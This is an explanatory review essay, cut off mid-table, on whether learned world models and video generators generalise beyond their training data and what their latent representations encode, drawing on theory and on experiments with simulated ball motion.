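# Do learned world models generalise beyond their training data, and what do their latents represent?

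## What world models are and what it means to test them outside their training data

A world model is a neural network trained to predict how an environment changes. The environment can be a video game, a robot's workbench or anything a camera films. Some world models predict the next image, while others predict an internal summary of it. Many also take an agent's next action as input. Researchers build world models to let agents practise or plan without acting in the real environment and, more recently, to generate video that a user can control.

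Definitions of "world model" vary. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) applies the term to any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) uses a narrower definition that excludes models that only generate plausible video. The broader definition is more useful for asking what such networks learn, because some of the most informative experiments on generalisation use video generators.

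A network that predicts its training recordings well may have learned the rule for how things move, or many patterns that happen to hold in those recordings. The two would lead to different predictions only in cases that the recordings do not cover.

### A ball on a screen

Take a ball that crosses a screen at constant speed. Its state $s_t$ consists of its position $p_t$ and its velocity $v_t$ at time $t$. The true transition $f$ turns each state into the next: it adds the velocity to the position and leaves the velocity alone. If an agent can push the ball, the push is the action $a_t$, and $f$ adds it to the velocity. In general,

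$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).$$

A world model usually has no access to $s_t$. It receives observations, $x_t = g(s_t)$, where the renderer $g$ draws the state as an image. From the images and actions so far, the model's encoder $h$ computes a latent $z_t$, a vector or set of vectors, and the learned dynamics $\hat f$ predict the latent that comes next:

$$z_t = h(x_{\le t}, a_{<t}), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \hat f(z_t, a_t).$$

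Feeding $\hat z_{t+1}$ back into $\hat f$ gives a prediction two steps ahead, and repeating this gives a chain of predictions called a rollout. The notation follows *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026), which assumes that $f$ and $g$ are deterministic.

A single frame shows the ball's position but not its velocity, so the encoder has to compare at least two. For this reason, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), who trained video models on simulated balls in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, supplied three opening frames. If the ball moves at constant velocity, a network could predict its next position from the last two, using $p_{t+1} = 2p_t - p_{t-1}$, without storing a speed anywhere. Zhu therefore warns against confusing the latent $z$ with the environment's state $s$. The network constructs $z$ from its history, and $z$ need not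 match $s$ one to one. The state $s$ may also differ from what theorists call the causal state, the smallest summary of the past that still allows the best possible prediction.

### Three families of model

*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 papers, sorts world models by the space in which they make predictions: an agent's compact latent space, the space of images and video, or a space of learned features that are not decoded back into images.

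The modern line of latent dynamics models for agents starts with *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). Its training data came from 10,000 runs of a car-racing game by an agent that acted at random. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learned to compress each frame into 32 numbers and reconstruct the frame from them, with a loss that measured the difference between the original and the reconstruction. A recurrent network took those numbers, the action and its own running memory as input, and output a probability distribution over the next 32 numbers. Neither network received the game's score, which was used only to train a controller with 867 parameters. The controller averaged 632 points when its only input was the VAE's numbers. Adding the recurrent network's memory raised the average to 906, just over the 900 needed to solve the game. The gain is consistent with the memory holding information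 that a single frame lacks, such as speed, though a score cannot establish that.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which trains its encoder and dynamics together on the agent's own experience. The model takes in sensor readings, often images, and past actions. The loss has three terms. The prediction term penalises errors in reconstructing the input and in predicting the reward and whether the episode continues. The dynamics term measures the gap between the distribution of latents that the dynamics predict and the one that the encoder computes once the input arrives, and training adjusts the dynamics to close it. The representation term measures the same gap but has a tenth of the weight, and it adjusts the encoder so that its latents become easier to predict. The dynamics and representation terms switch off when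 the gap falls below a fixed floor, because otherwise the model could make prediction trivial by removing the information from its latents. The agent then learns its behaviour inside the model's rollouts. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that a later version, Dreamer 4, learns Minecraft from recorded play without any contact with the game.

The DreamerV3 loss has no term for velocity, so the latents encode velocity only to the extent that it helps reconstruct images, predict rewards or predict the next latent.

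Video generators also begin with an autoencoder, which compresses a whole clip into a code $z_0$. Another network learns to turn noise into such codes. In flow matching, as set out in *L3G-World* (2026), training mixes the code with random noise $\epsilon$ in some proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1, so that $z_\tau = (1-\tau)z_0 + \tau\epsilon$, and the network $v_\theta$ has to predict the direction from clean code to noise. Its loss is

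$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(z_\tau, \tau) - (\epsilon - z_0) \big\|^2 .$$

To make a clip, the model starts from pure noise, follows the predicted direction backwards in steps and decodes the result. Diffusion models use a closely related method. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes the company's Sora model as a network that predicts clean patches of compressed video from noisy ones and a text prompt.

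This kind of loss rewards clips that resemble the training clips, given the prompt or the opening frames. It does not specifically train the model to represent a state or to predict each moment from the one before. In Kang and colleagues' models, every patch of a clip can draw on every other patch, including later ones. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) therefore describes video generators as neither causal nor controllable by actions by default; developers who want either property have to build it in.

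The word "latent" can mean different things here. The code $z_0$ is a latent of the autoencoder, but it is essentially a compressed picture, and *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) counts predicting it as predicting observations. Finding out whether a video generator contains anything like the ball's velocity mostly means examining activations inside the network that removes the noise. Many generators have no compact state. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) separates those that keep their history implicitly, in a window of past context, from those that compress it into a few variables.

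Joint-embedding predictors have no decoder. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) removes patches from videos, encodes what remains and trains a predictor to supply the latents of the missing patches. A slowly updated copy of the encoder computes the target latents from the full video, and the loss is the absolute difference between predicted and target latents. Assran and colleagues argue that pixel prediction emphasises unpredictable detail, such as the exact position of each blade of grass, while a model that predicts latents can concentrate on the path of a moving object. Zhu points out that predicting latents has a degenerate solution, in which the encoder outputs the same constant for every input, making prediction perfect but the latents useless. To prevent this, V-JEPA 2 takes its targets from the slow copy and blocks the training signal from passing through them.

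To predict the effects of actions, rather than only fill in missing patches, the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video. It takes in latents, the arm's pose and its actions, and predicts the latents of the next frame. Its loss is the sum of the error of one-step predictions, which start from true latents, and the error of a two-step rollout. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that Yann LeCun, a co-author and a leading advocate of this approach, has since left Meta to build world models at his startup AMI.

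### Five relations between test and training data

Suppose a model learns from clips of balls moving at constant speed, measured in pixels per frame. The last column of the table gives the output of a model that has no rule and imitates the most similar training clip. Kang and colleagues call this kind of imitation case-based generalisation.

| Relation | Training clips | Test clip | Result of copying the nearest clip |
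|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | Speeds throughout 1 to 4 | A new clip at 2.7 | About 2.7 |
| Interpolation across a gap | Speeds 1 to 2 and 3 to 4 | 2.5 | 2 or 3 |
| New combination | Red balls at 1 to 2, blue balls at 3 to 4 | A red ball at 3.5 | A red ball that slows down, or a fast one that turns blue |
| Extrapolation | Speeds 1 to 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Changed rule | Constant speeds 1 to 4 | A ball that loses a tenth of its speed every frame | Constant speed |

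The one-line rule for constant motion gives the right answer in every row except the last. Within the training distribution, copying gives nearly the same answer as the rule, and the difference shrinks as the training clips get denser, so low error is weak evidence that a model has learned a rule. Testing in a gap is better but still imperfect, because averaging the neighbours at 2 and 3 also gives 2.5. Extrapolation rules out averaging, because no average of speeds between 1 and 4 equals 6. The early survey *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (2024) also ranked extrapolation above interpolation as a mark of a world model.

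Kang and colleagues treat new combinations of familiar elements as a case between familiar and unfamiliar data, and think this case has more practical value. That seems right, because nobody can film every combination of object, speed and place. A useful model therefore has to recombine what it learned in training.

Changing the rule changes $f$ itself, whereas the other cases in the table vary only the states. Zhu adds an index for the environment to the transition. This index is fixed within an episode but may differ between episodes, and the model usually has to infer it from the history. The test is therefore fair only if the opening frames contain evidence of the change. If the ball starts to brake after those frames, no model can foresee it, and even one that has learned constant motion perfectly will get it wrong.

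Testing a video model outside its training data requires knowing what that data contains. Kang and colleagues know because they produced every clip with a simulator and trained their generators from scratch, so that unknown pretraining data could not interfere. Their autoencoder had seen other images and video, but they kept it fixed and checked that it reproduced their clips accurately. For Sora, OpenAI withheld model and implementation details and named no datasets. A ball moving at an unusual speed may be new to Sora, or Sora may have trained on thousands of similar examples, so an outsider cannot confidently call the test "out of distribution".

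For some models, we can only partly tell whether a test lies outside the training data. Assran and colleagues list their sources, five public collections with 22 million samples, but the list does not show which speeds occur in them. They also ran V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in its 62 hours of robot video, but nobody can say how new a table with a cup on it is relative to the million or so hours of video used to train the frozen encoder. Even with complete records, a claim that a test is outside the training data has to name the variable or combination of variables, because a ball's speed and size can each fall within the training range while the pair of values lies outside anything in the data.

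### What "the latents represent velocity" can mean

Generalisation tests examine outputs. Other experiments examine the latents, and there a good deal of confusion comes from one verb.

In the weakest sense, saying that a model's latents represent velocity means that velocity can be read out of them. Researchers test this by training a probe, a small predictor, on the frozen model's latents, and they call velocity decodable if the probe succeeds. This is a low bar, because any latent that keeps the last two frames contains the velocity as the difference between two positions, even if the model never computes that difference. *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) therefore requires a check that the supposed world model is not a trivial consequence of the network's data or task.

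A stronger reading is that the model uses velocity, so its next prediction depends on that part of the latent. Li and colleagues require the computation to pass through the simplified state on its way from input to output. One can test for use by removing the velocity information and checking which predictions get worse, or by altering it and checking whether the model predicts the ball where a faster ball would be. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, distinguish use from whether the state can be set from outside the model. The state was decodable in every model they trained, but edits guided by the probes worked in some and failed in others.

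The sentence can also mean that the velocity in the latents evolves as the real velocity does. When the model runs for twenty steps on its own output, a velocity that was correct and in use at the start may fade, so the predicted ball slows down while the real one rolls on. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a model faithful if its latent dynamics track the environment's and its latents preserve the full state. Both conditions are needed, because a constant latent is perfectly predictable but represents nothing. Velocity is a demanding example for all three senses because it was harder to decode than position in the simple control tasks Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider studied, especially in models trained on images.

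### The dispute over video generators

In February 2024 OpenAI presented Sora and called the scaling of video generators "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". As evidence, it cited behaviour that nobody had built in, such as scenes staying consistent as the camera moved and people and objects often persisting while out of view. It also acknowledged that Sora did not model shattering glass accurately and that food did not always change when eaten.

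The usual objection to world models is that they only predict pixels. Wang and colleagues state this more carefully, arguing that current world models sample from the visual patterns of their training data and do not solve for how a physical system evolves. In *对话智源王仲远*, an interview with 董 (2026), Wang Zhongyuan, head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, argued that a world model must predict the next physical state, whereas a video generator will readily produce a herd of flying pigs. He also doubts joint-embedding predictors, because he thinks the evolution of visual features is not the evolution of physical law.

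Neither side's examples settle much. "Only predicts pixels" describes a network's training objective but not what the network computes to meet it. Predicting the pixels of a moving ball, for example, requires its velocity or something equivalent. A video of a flying pig doesn't show that a model fails to represent physics, since a conventional physics engine will also produce one if the user switches gravity off. But objects persist in nearly all filmed footage, so a model could reproduce object persistence, Sora's most impressive behaviour, by imitation alone.

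## What accurate prediction does and does not force a model to learn

Suppose a model trains on balls whose speed $v$ lies between 1 and 4 pixels per frame, and consider two rules that it could end up with. One keeps the speed. The other also keeps it, but clips it to the training range:

$$\hat v_{\text{keep}} = v, \qquad \hat v_{\text{clip}} = \min(\max(v, 1), 4).$$

The rules agree on every training video, so both have zero training error. If the opening frames show a ball at speed 6, the keeping rule predicts its motion exactly, but the clipping rule moves it only 4 pixels per frame, so the prediction is 2 pixels behind after one frame and 20 behind after ten. More training videos with speeds between 1 and 4 would not help, because the two rules agree at all of those speeds. Any other function that equals $v$ on that range also fits the training data perfectly, and its value at 6 can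 be anything.

When several rules fit the data, the architecture can determine which one a model learns. A model that can only output a weighted sum of the last two positions must learn $2p_t - p_{t-1}$, which is right at every speed, once it fits balls at several positions and speeds. Most neural networks are more flexible. With the common function $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = \max(u, 0)$, a network can express the keeping rule for positive speeds as $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ and the clipping rule as $1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(v-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v-4)$. Which one it learns then depends on the bias of the training procedure. A penalty on large weights would probably favour the keeping rule here because it is simpler, but in a network that maps images to images, the correct law need not be the fit with the smallest penalty. Pretraining on faster objects could also help, although speed 6 might then no longer be outside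 the training data. Kang and colleagues' video models, which had no such pretraining, extrapolated poorly.

### The least that a predictor has to remember

Accurate prediction does force a model to keep some information about the past. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, worked out the minimum. They count two histories as equivalent if both give the same probabilities for every possible future:

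$$x_{\le t} \sim x'_{\le t} \iff P(x_{>t} \mid x_{\le t}) = P(x_{>t} \mid x'_{\le t}).$$

A causal state is the set of all histories that give the same predictions about the future. For example, a random string of 0s and 1s might have 1s only in blocks of even length. Predicting the rest of the string requires knowing only whether the current block has an even or odd number of 1s so far, so the process has two causal states, however long the history. But no fixed window of recent symbols is always enough to predict it, because a block can be longer than the window.

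Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the causal state predicts the future as well as the complete history does, and that it is a function of any other summary that predicts equally well. The latents of an optimal predictor must therefore contain the causal state in some form. They may also contain much more, since a network that stores all its past frames meets the same requirement.

The minimal summary is unique, except on histories that have probability zero. Shalizi and Crutchfield remark that an equally accurate and equally simple rival could treat those histories differently. When training speeds stop at 4, a history with a ball at speed 6 has probability zero, so the theorem does not rule out the clipping rule. The minimal summary is also defined for predicting the whole future, so a model that only has to predict the next few frames can merge histories whose futures diverge later.

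Causal states can be coarser than the environment's true state, because some differences in the state never affect later observations. For example, if the balls have different masses, the same push changes a heavy ball's speed less, so opening frames that show one push reveal a ball's mass. If nothing pushes either ball again, a heavy ball and a light ball with the same position and velocity will look identical from then on. Their histories share a causal state, so an optimal predictor can discard the mass.

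This changes when further pushes are possible. For systems that receive inputs, such as an agent's actions or a choice of camera viewpoint, Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, compare futures under given future inputs. With past inputs now included in the history,

$$x_{\le t} \sim x'_{\le t} \iff P(x_{>t} \mid x_{\le t}, a_{\ge t}) = P(x_{>t} \mid x'_{\le t}, a_{\ge t}) \quad \text{for all } a_{\ge t}.$$

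Each additional sequence of possible inputs adds a condition that two histories must meet to share a causal state, so adding inputs can split causal states but never merge them. If pushes are added, for example, an optimal predictor must keep a ball's mass, because heavy and light balls respond differently to a push. Brodjian and colleagues use this argument to explain their editing experiments on a board game and on moving discs. They also point out that the splitting has a limit, because two histories that leave the same probabilities over the environment's state always share a causal state. If a ball has vanished and could be in either of two places, prediction can force a model to hold the two probabilities but not the ball's actual position.

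What a model must learn to predict accurately depends on which inputs occur in training as well as which are possible. Barnett and Crutchfield describe a device that outputs 1 only when its current and previous inputs are both 0. When the inputs are coin flips, predicting the output requires one bit of memory, to store the previous input. When every input is 1, the output is always 0, so predicting it requires no memory. Similarly, a world model trained only on recordings in which nobody pushes a ball can predict them accurately without learning how the ball responds to a push, however many recordings it gets.

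### Theorems about capable agents

A different line of theory starts from what an agent can do and asks what it must have learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. Its transition probabilities stay fixed, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has to achieve each goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. Under these assumptions, its choices alone determine the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

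$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof has the agent return to a state and repeat an action $n$ times, and lets it choose between making the outcome of interest occur at most $r$ times and making it occur more than $r$ times. The agent's actions show which goal it is pursuing. If $P = 0.7$ and $n = 100$, an optimal agent pursues "more than $r$" while $r$ is small and switches at about $r = 70$, so the switching point gives $P$ to within about 0.01. Imperfect agents switch less precisely. For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula bounds the error at 0.24 when $n = 11$ and 0.075 when $n = 101$.

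The argument depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal for immediate outcomes while its choices contain no information about the transition probabilities. Even a capable agent may make large relative errors on rare transitions. However, the assumptions may be stricter than necessary. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, but a version of the procedure still recovered the transitions with low average error.

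Coping with a changed environment is harder than handling new goals in a fixed one. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies the harder case, treating the environment as a network of variables linked by cause and effect. An agent sees some of the variables and makes one decision, which does not affect the environment. Before it decides, someone intervenes, for example by fixing a variable or shifting an object's position, and tells the agent what has changed. If the agent decides optimally, without retraining, under all such interventions and all random mixtures of them, its decisions are enough to recover the causal network linking all the variables that affect its success. The result holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions are finely tuned. If the agent performs slightly below optimal, the recovered probabilities have proportionally small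 errors and the recovered network may miss weak causal links.

This proof also uses switching points. Richens and Everitt consider one intervention under which decision A is best and another under which B is best, and apply the first with probability $q$ and the second otherwise. As $q$ rises, the agent's decision switches from B to A at the value where both have equal expected value. Each switching point gives an equation for the unknown probabilities, and enough of these equations determine the network. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under these interventions.

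These strong results are easy to misapply to trained networks, because they assume that the agent already succeeds across long goals or many interventions. Low error on data like the training data does not establish that assumption. A controller built on the clipping rule, for example, would no longer satisfy it once someone set a ball's speed to 6. The theorems also do not imply that training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. For example, recordings of two correlated variables generally fit causation in either direction unless there are interventions or further assumptions.

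The theorems also do not apply directly to a video generator, which has no goals and makes no decisions. Where they do apply, they show that someone could compute a world model from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that this does not show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. Their proof assumes that the agent sees the full state, a restriction that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) sets out to remove.

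### When latents must match the true variables

A model that keeps the whole state may still store it in unrecognisable coordinates. The same problem arises in nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent hidden variables from observations that mix them in an unknown, nonlinear way. Without further assumptions, it has no unique solution. For example, if x and y are independent standard Gaussian variables, rotating each point (x, y) about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin gives two new variables that are also independent and have the same distribution, so no number of separate observations can distinguish the new pair from the original. According to *SplitJEPA* (2026), this ambiguity is central to nonlinear latent-variable models, because it preserves all the information about the state but leaves its parameterisation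 undetermined.

Pairs of successive observations can remove much of the ambiguity. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, studied LeJEPA, a joint-embedding method whose training pulls the latents of related observations together while keeping the overall distribution of latents Gaussian. They assume that the hidden variables are independent and Gaussian, and that each evolves as

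$$s' = \rho s + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values. They proved that the best possible latents are then a rotation or reflection of the true variables.

Nonlinear distortions make the latents less predictable. Any function of a Gaussian variable splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If the variable has a correlation of $\rho$ from one observation to the next, the part of degree $d$ has a correlation of $\rho^d$. At $\rho = 0.9$, the first three correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Since the training loss falls as the correlation rises, the optimum is purely linear. The guarantee still holds approximately when training is imperfect. With one hidden variable of variance 1, $\rho = 0.9$ and a loss 10% above its minimum, the bound on the squared error is about 0.12, provided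 that the latents have the required variance.

A rotation can still put 0.8 times one variable plus 0.6 times another into a single latent. A linear probe can undo the rotation, but *DSReg* (2026) treats recovery up to a rotation as the weaker kind and aims to identify each variable separately. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) derives guarantees from predicting the effects of actions. It assumes, much as nonlinear ICA does, that observations determine the state and that the data vary enough.

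The ball on the screen violates nearly all of Klindt and colleagues' assumptions. Its next position depends on its velocity, so the variables do not evolve independently. Its motion has no noise, and if it leaves the screen, the distribution of positions changes over time. A single frame does not determine its velocity. Speeds spread evenly between 1 and 4 are not Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues proved that, among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and an unchanging distribution, only Gaussian ones give the linear guarantee.

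If the theory's assumptions do not hold, its guarantee no longer applies, but training may still succeed, and whether it does has to be tested empirically. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider examined trained models on three simple control tasks and concluded that current objectives do not recover the process that generated the data. They suggest that either the theory's assumptions or the numerical implementations may be the cause.

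The Gaussian assumption also hides the problem of extrapolation, because a Gaussian variable can take any value, however rarely, so with unlimited data no speed lies outside the training distribution. If the training speeds stop at 4, the loss again does not constrain how the encoder represents a ball at speed 6.

### A definition and a trivial case

Given these gaps between prediction, behaviour and latents, it helps to have a definition that an experiment can check. Li and colleagues proposed one in July 2025. Let $\varphi$ map the full state of the world to a simplified one, such as velocity alone, and let $q$ be a probe. The latents contain a world model if, to a good approximation,

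$$q(z_t) = \varphi(s_t),$$

where $q$ and $\varphi$ both come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear functions. Without that restriction, a sufficiently complicated probe could do all the work itself.

To rule out trivial cases, they call the world model "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers $\varphi(s_t)$ directly from the network's input, and "emergent" only if no equally simple function recovers it from the output. Separately, they call the world model "causal" if some varying aspect of the output depends on the latents only through $q(z_t)$.

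A simple example is a network that predicts the next frame from two images of a single white ball on a black background. The ball's position is the brightness-weighted average of the pixel coordinates, which is a linear function of the image as long as the ball's total brightness stays the same. The velocity is then linear in the two images, so a linear probe can read it from an untrained network that just copies its input. The velocity therefore meets the basic definition but not the "learned" condition, however long the network trains. The ball's next position also fails the "emergent" condition, since it is linear in the predicted frame. A researcher would learn something from a linear probe only with a harder scene, such as one with several balls of varying brightness that sometimes hide one another.

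Li and colleagues give a less obvious example, based on a theorem of Floris Takens. If a smooth deterministic system has $n$ state variables, a window of $2n+1$ successive readings of just one quantity usually contains a distorted copy of the entire state. Latents may therefore mirror the full state because the input window already contains it. To check this, Li and colleagues suggest fitting the same kind of probe to a random function of the input.

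Li and colleagues' definition concerns how a network computes, which puts it in conflict with that of Richens and colleagues. Li and colleagues consider a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up move sequences in a table, and think it unhelpful to say the program has a model of the game. But a table that listed a good action for every history and every goal would satisfy Richens and colleagues' theorem, because anyone could compute the transition probabilities from it. Li and colleagues' view seems more useful for questions about generalisation, since a table has no entries for cases its makers left out. However, their definition covers only the representation of the current state and leaves out how actions change it.

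Between speeds 1 and 4, a network that follows the clipping rule can pass every one of these tests, and Li and colleagues allow for a "local" world model that holds only for some states of the world. If the clipping happens in the encoder, a probe at speed 6 would read 4. If it happens in the dynamics, the probe would correctly read 6, but the predicted ball would move at 4.

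## Video models trained from scratch on simple mechanics

A network that limits speeds to its training range fits the training videos as well as one that has learned inertia, so only an experiment can show which kind of rule real networks learn. Kang and colleagues (ICML 2025) ran one using videos of moving balls from a two-dimensional physics simulator.

### Inside and outside the training range

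The clips show three kinds of motion. In uniform motion, one ball crosses the screen at constant velocity. In an elastic collision, two balls of different sizes meet head-on and rebound without losing energy. In parabolic fall, a ball starts with some horizontal speed and falls under constant gravity. All balls have the same density, so a ball's size determines its mass.

The simulated world is 10 units wide, and each clip has 32 frames, a tenth of a second apart. In the training clips, the balls had speeds from 1 to 4 and radii from 0.7 to 1.5. The team tested each model on new clips within these ranges and on clips outside them, which had slower balls (speeds of 0 to 0.8), faster balls (4.5 to 6), smaller balls (radii of 0.3 to 0.6), larger balls (1.5 to 2.0), or balls whose speed and size were both outside the training ranges.

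Kang and colleagues trained diffusion transformers, the same type of video generator as Sora, for each kind of motion. The models had 22, 90 or 310 million parameters and learned from 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million clips. They also trained a model with 456 million parameters, but only on the largest set of uniform-motion clips. Every model received the first three frames of a clip and generated the rest.

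To score a generated clip, a program locates each ball by averaging the positions of its coloured pixels, then computes its velocity from the change in position between frames. The error is the average difference between this velocity, $\hat v$, and the simulator's velocity, $v$:

$$e = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\left|\hat v^{\,i}_t - v^{\,i}_t\right|.$$

Here $N$ is the number of balls, and $T$ is the set of frames in which they are completely in view. For collisions, only frames after the impact count. The program makes small mistakes even on the simulator's own clips, which gives uniform motion an error floor of 0.010. Compressing and reconstructing those clips with the frozen autoencoder raised the error only from 0.0099 to 0.0105.

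On uniform motion, the 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million clips had an error of 0.012 for familiar speeds and sizes, close to the lowest possible, and 0.427 for unfamiliar ones. More data and larger models helped only within the training range, where the smallest model's error with 30,000 clips was 0.022. Outside it, the 90-million-parameter model's error was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million, and the largest model did no better. In collisions and parabolic fall, errors outside the range were also at least about ten times those inside it. Training for three times as long made little difference.

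The 0.427 figure is an average over tests with an unfamiliar radius, an unfamiliar speed or both, so it does not show what the model does at speed 6. A model that clips would have an error of about 1.0 on tests spread evenly over the unfamiliar speeds, and almost none when only the radius is unfamiliar. Depending on the mix of tests, its average could be the same as that of a model that fails in some other way.

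Difficulty inferring unusual speeds from three frames is unlikely to be the main reason the models fail outside the training range. To test this explanation, Kang and colleagues also gave some collision models the initial state, either as numbers or as a written description. This made almost no difference to the error inside the training range. Outside it, the numbers increased the error slightly and the text increased it much more. The test is not conclusive, because a number outside the training range is also an unfamiliar input.

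### Gaps in the training data

To study interpolation, the team trained models on uniform motion with the middle speeds missing, always using 200,000 clips. In the most extreme case, training speeds ran from 1.0 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4.0. When the opening frames showed a ball at an intermediate speed, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the two training ranges. With a narrower gap, the models got most of the missing speeds right. They also improved when the team put part of the missing range back. Because the number of clips stayed the same, the improvement came from the wider spread of speeds.

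Each collision can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the two balls' initial speeds. Kang and colleagues removed square regions of this plot from the training data and measured the error after impact. The error depended on whether a collision fell inside the convex hull of the training data, the shape that a rubber band stretched around all the training points would enclose. Errors were large outside the hull, but in the holes inside it they stayed close to those on speeds covered by the training data, even when the hole was very large.

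Being inside the hull is not enough, however. In the uniform-motion experiment, the models failed at a speed of 2.5, which lies inside the hull of the two narrow ranges. A likely reason is that a hole surrounded by training data removes pairs of speeds but no individual speed. Training data without collisions in which both balls move at between 2 and 3 can still include a ball at 2.5 hitting one at 1.5. The collision test is therefore closer to a test of new combinations, whereas the uniform-motion models had never seen any ball at 2.5.

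Success inside a hole also does not require the law of collisions. If the balls have masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and velocities $v_1$ and $v_2$, the first ball leaves the collision with velocity

$$v_1' = \frac{(m_1-m_2)\,v_1 + 2m_2\,v_2}{m_1+m_2}.$$

For given masses, the outcome is a weighted sum of the two initial velocities. A suitable average of the outcomes around the hole in the training data therefore gives the right answer inside the hole, and a network could find that average without representing momentum or energy.

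### New combinations of objects

For more complex scenes, Kang and colleagues used PHYRE, a simulator in which objects fall and hit one another. Each scene contains a red ball and four kinds of object chosen from eight, including balls, bars and jars, some of them fixed in place. This gives 70 possible combinations, which the team calls templates. The team trained models on 6, 30 or 60 templates, with 100,000 clips of each, and tested them on 10 others. Since everything starts at rest, the models needed only the first frame as input.

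Ten people watched the generated clips and judged, on first impression, whether each one obeyed the laws of physics. The table gives the average share of clips they judged implausible.

| Training templates | Parameters (millions) | Implausible clips, familiar templates | Implausible clips, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 456 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 456 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 456 | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 90 | 3% | 24% |

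Two thirds of the clips of new templates looked wrong when the model was trained on 6 templates. Those 6 include every pair of the eight kinds of object, and most contacts involve two objects at a time, so a model that had learned how each pair interacts should have coped with most new scenes. The failures that the team shows include a grey ball that disappears and a rigid bar that breaks on contact and then becomes whole again.

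The fall to 10% is large, but the test used only 100 clips of new templates, and it measured plausibility rather than accuracy. Kang and colleagues note that some clips look reasonable to a viewer even though they differ from the simulator's result. Sometimes the image isn't detailed enough to determine the outcome, for example when a ball is within a pixel of fitting through a gap.

The cause of the improvement is also uncertain, because the set of 60 templates had ten times as many clips as the set of 6. Kang and colleagues credit the wider coverage of combinations. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give better evidence for this in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, where they trained diffusion models to draw simple shapes on request. They kept the total number of images at about 15,000 and varied how many colours each shape appeared in. With two colours per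 shape on average, the models correctly drew about 40% of the shape and colour combinations missing from training. With four, accuracy ranged from 59% to 100% depending on the setting, and with six or more it was 100%. Adding images of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy. Coverage did not help with every pair of attributes, though. Models trained on three quarters of the combinations of shape and number of objects still usually failed on the rest, mostly because they drew objects that touched and merged.

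Kang and colleagues' models could also combine whole events. In one experiment, half the training clips showed a blue square moving while a red ball stayed still, and the other half showed the ball bouncing off a wall while the square stayed still. The model correctly generated both motions at once. Another model learned from clips of two balls colliding and separate clips of a red ball hitting a wall. It correctly generated a collision near a wall, after which the blue ball rebounded. But when the training clips of bounces contained no red ball, the red ball sometimes vanished after a collision.

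### Signs of imitation

Kang and colleagues explain the vanishing ball as case-based generalisation, since the most similar training clips contained no red ball. They tested this more directly by training two models on clips of uniform motion at speeds of 2.5 to 4. One model's training clips showed only balls moving right, while the other's also included mirror images of those clips. They then tested both models at speeds of 1 to 2.5. The model trained without mirrored clips kept the balls moving right but often made them too fast. The model trained with mirrored clips sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction just after the opening frames.

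This is good evidence against a learned law of inertia, because inertia works the same way in a mirror image, so the extra clips should have changed nothing. It is weaker evidence that the model copies the *nearest* clip. A ball moving right at speed 1 differs in velocity by 1.5 from the slowest training ball moving right, but by 3.5 from the slowest one moving left. A reversal is the nearest match only if similarity is measured some other way. Alternatively, the model's prediction of a slow ball's direction might be uncertain, and it might sample one of the two directions in its training data.

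The team next asked which features determine the match. They compared colour, shape, size and speed in pairs. For each pair, they trained on two combinations and tested on the other two. For example, they trained a model on red balls and blue squares, and it then continued clips of red squares and blue balls. Immediately after the opening frames, the red squares turned into balls and the blue balls into squares. The team found no exception in 1,400 tests.

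| Attributes compared | What the models did with the unseen combinations |
|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Kept the colour and changed the shape |
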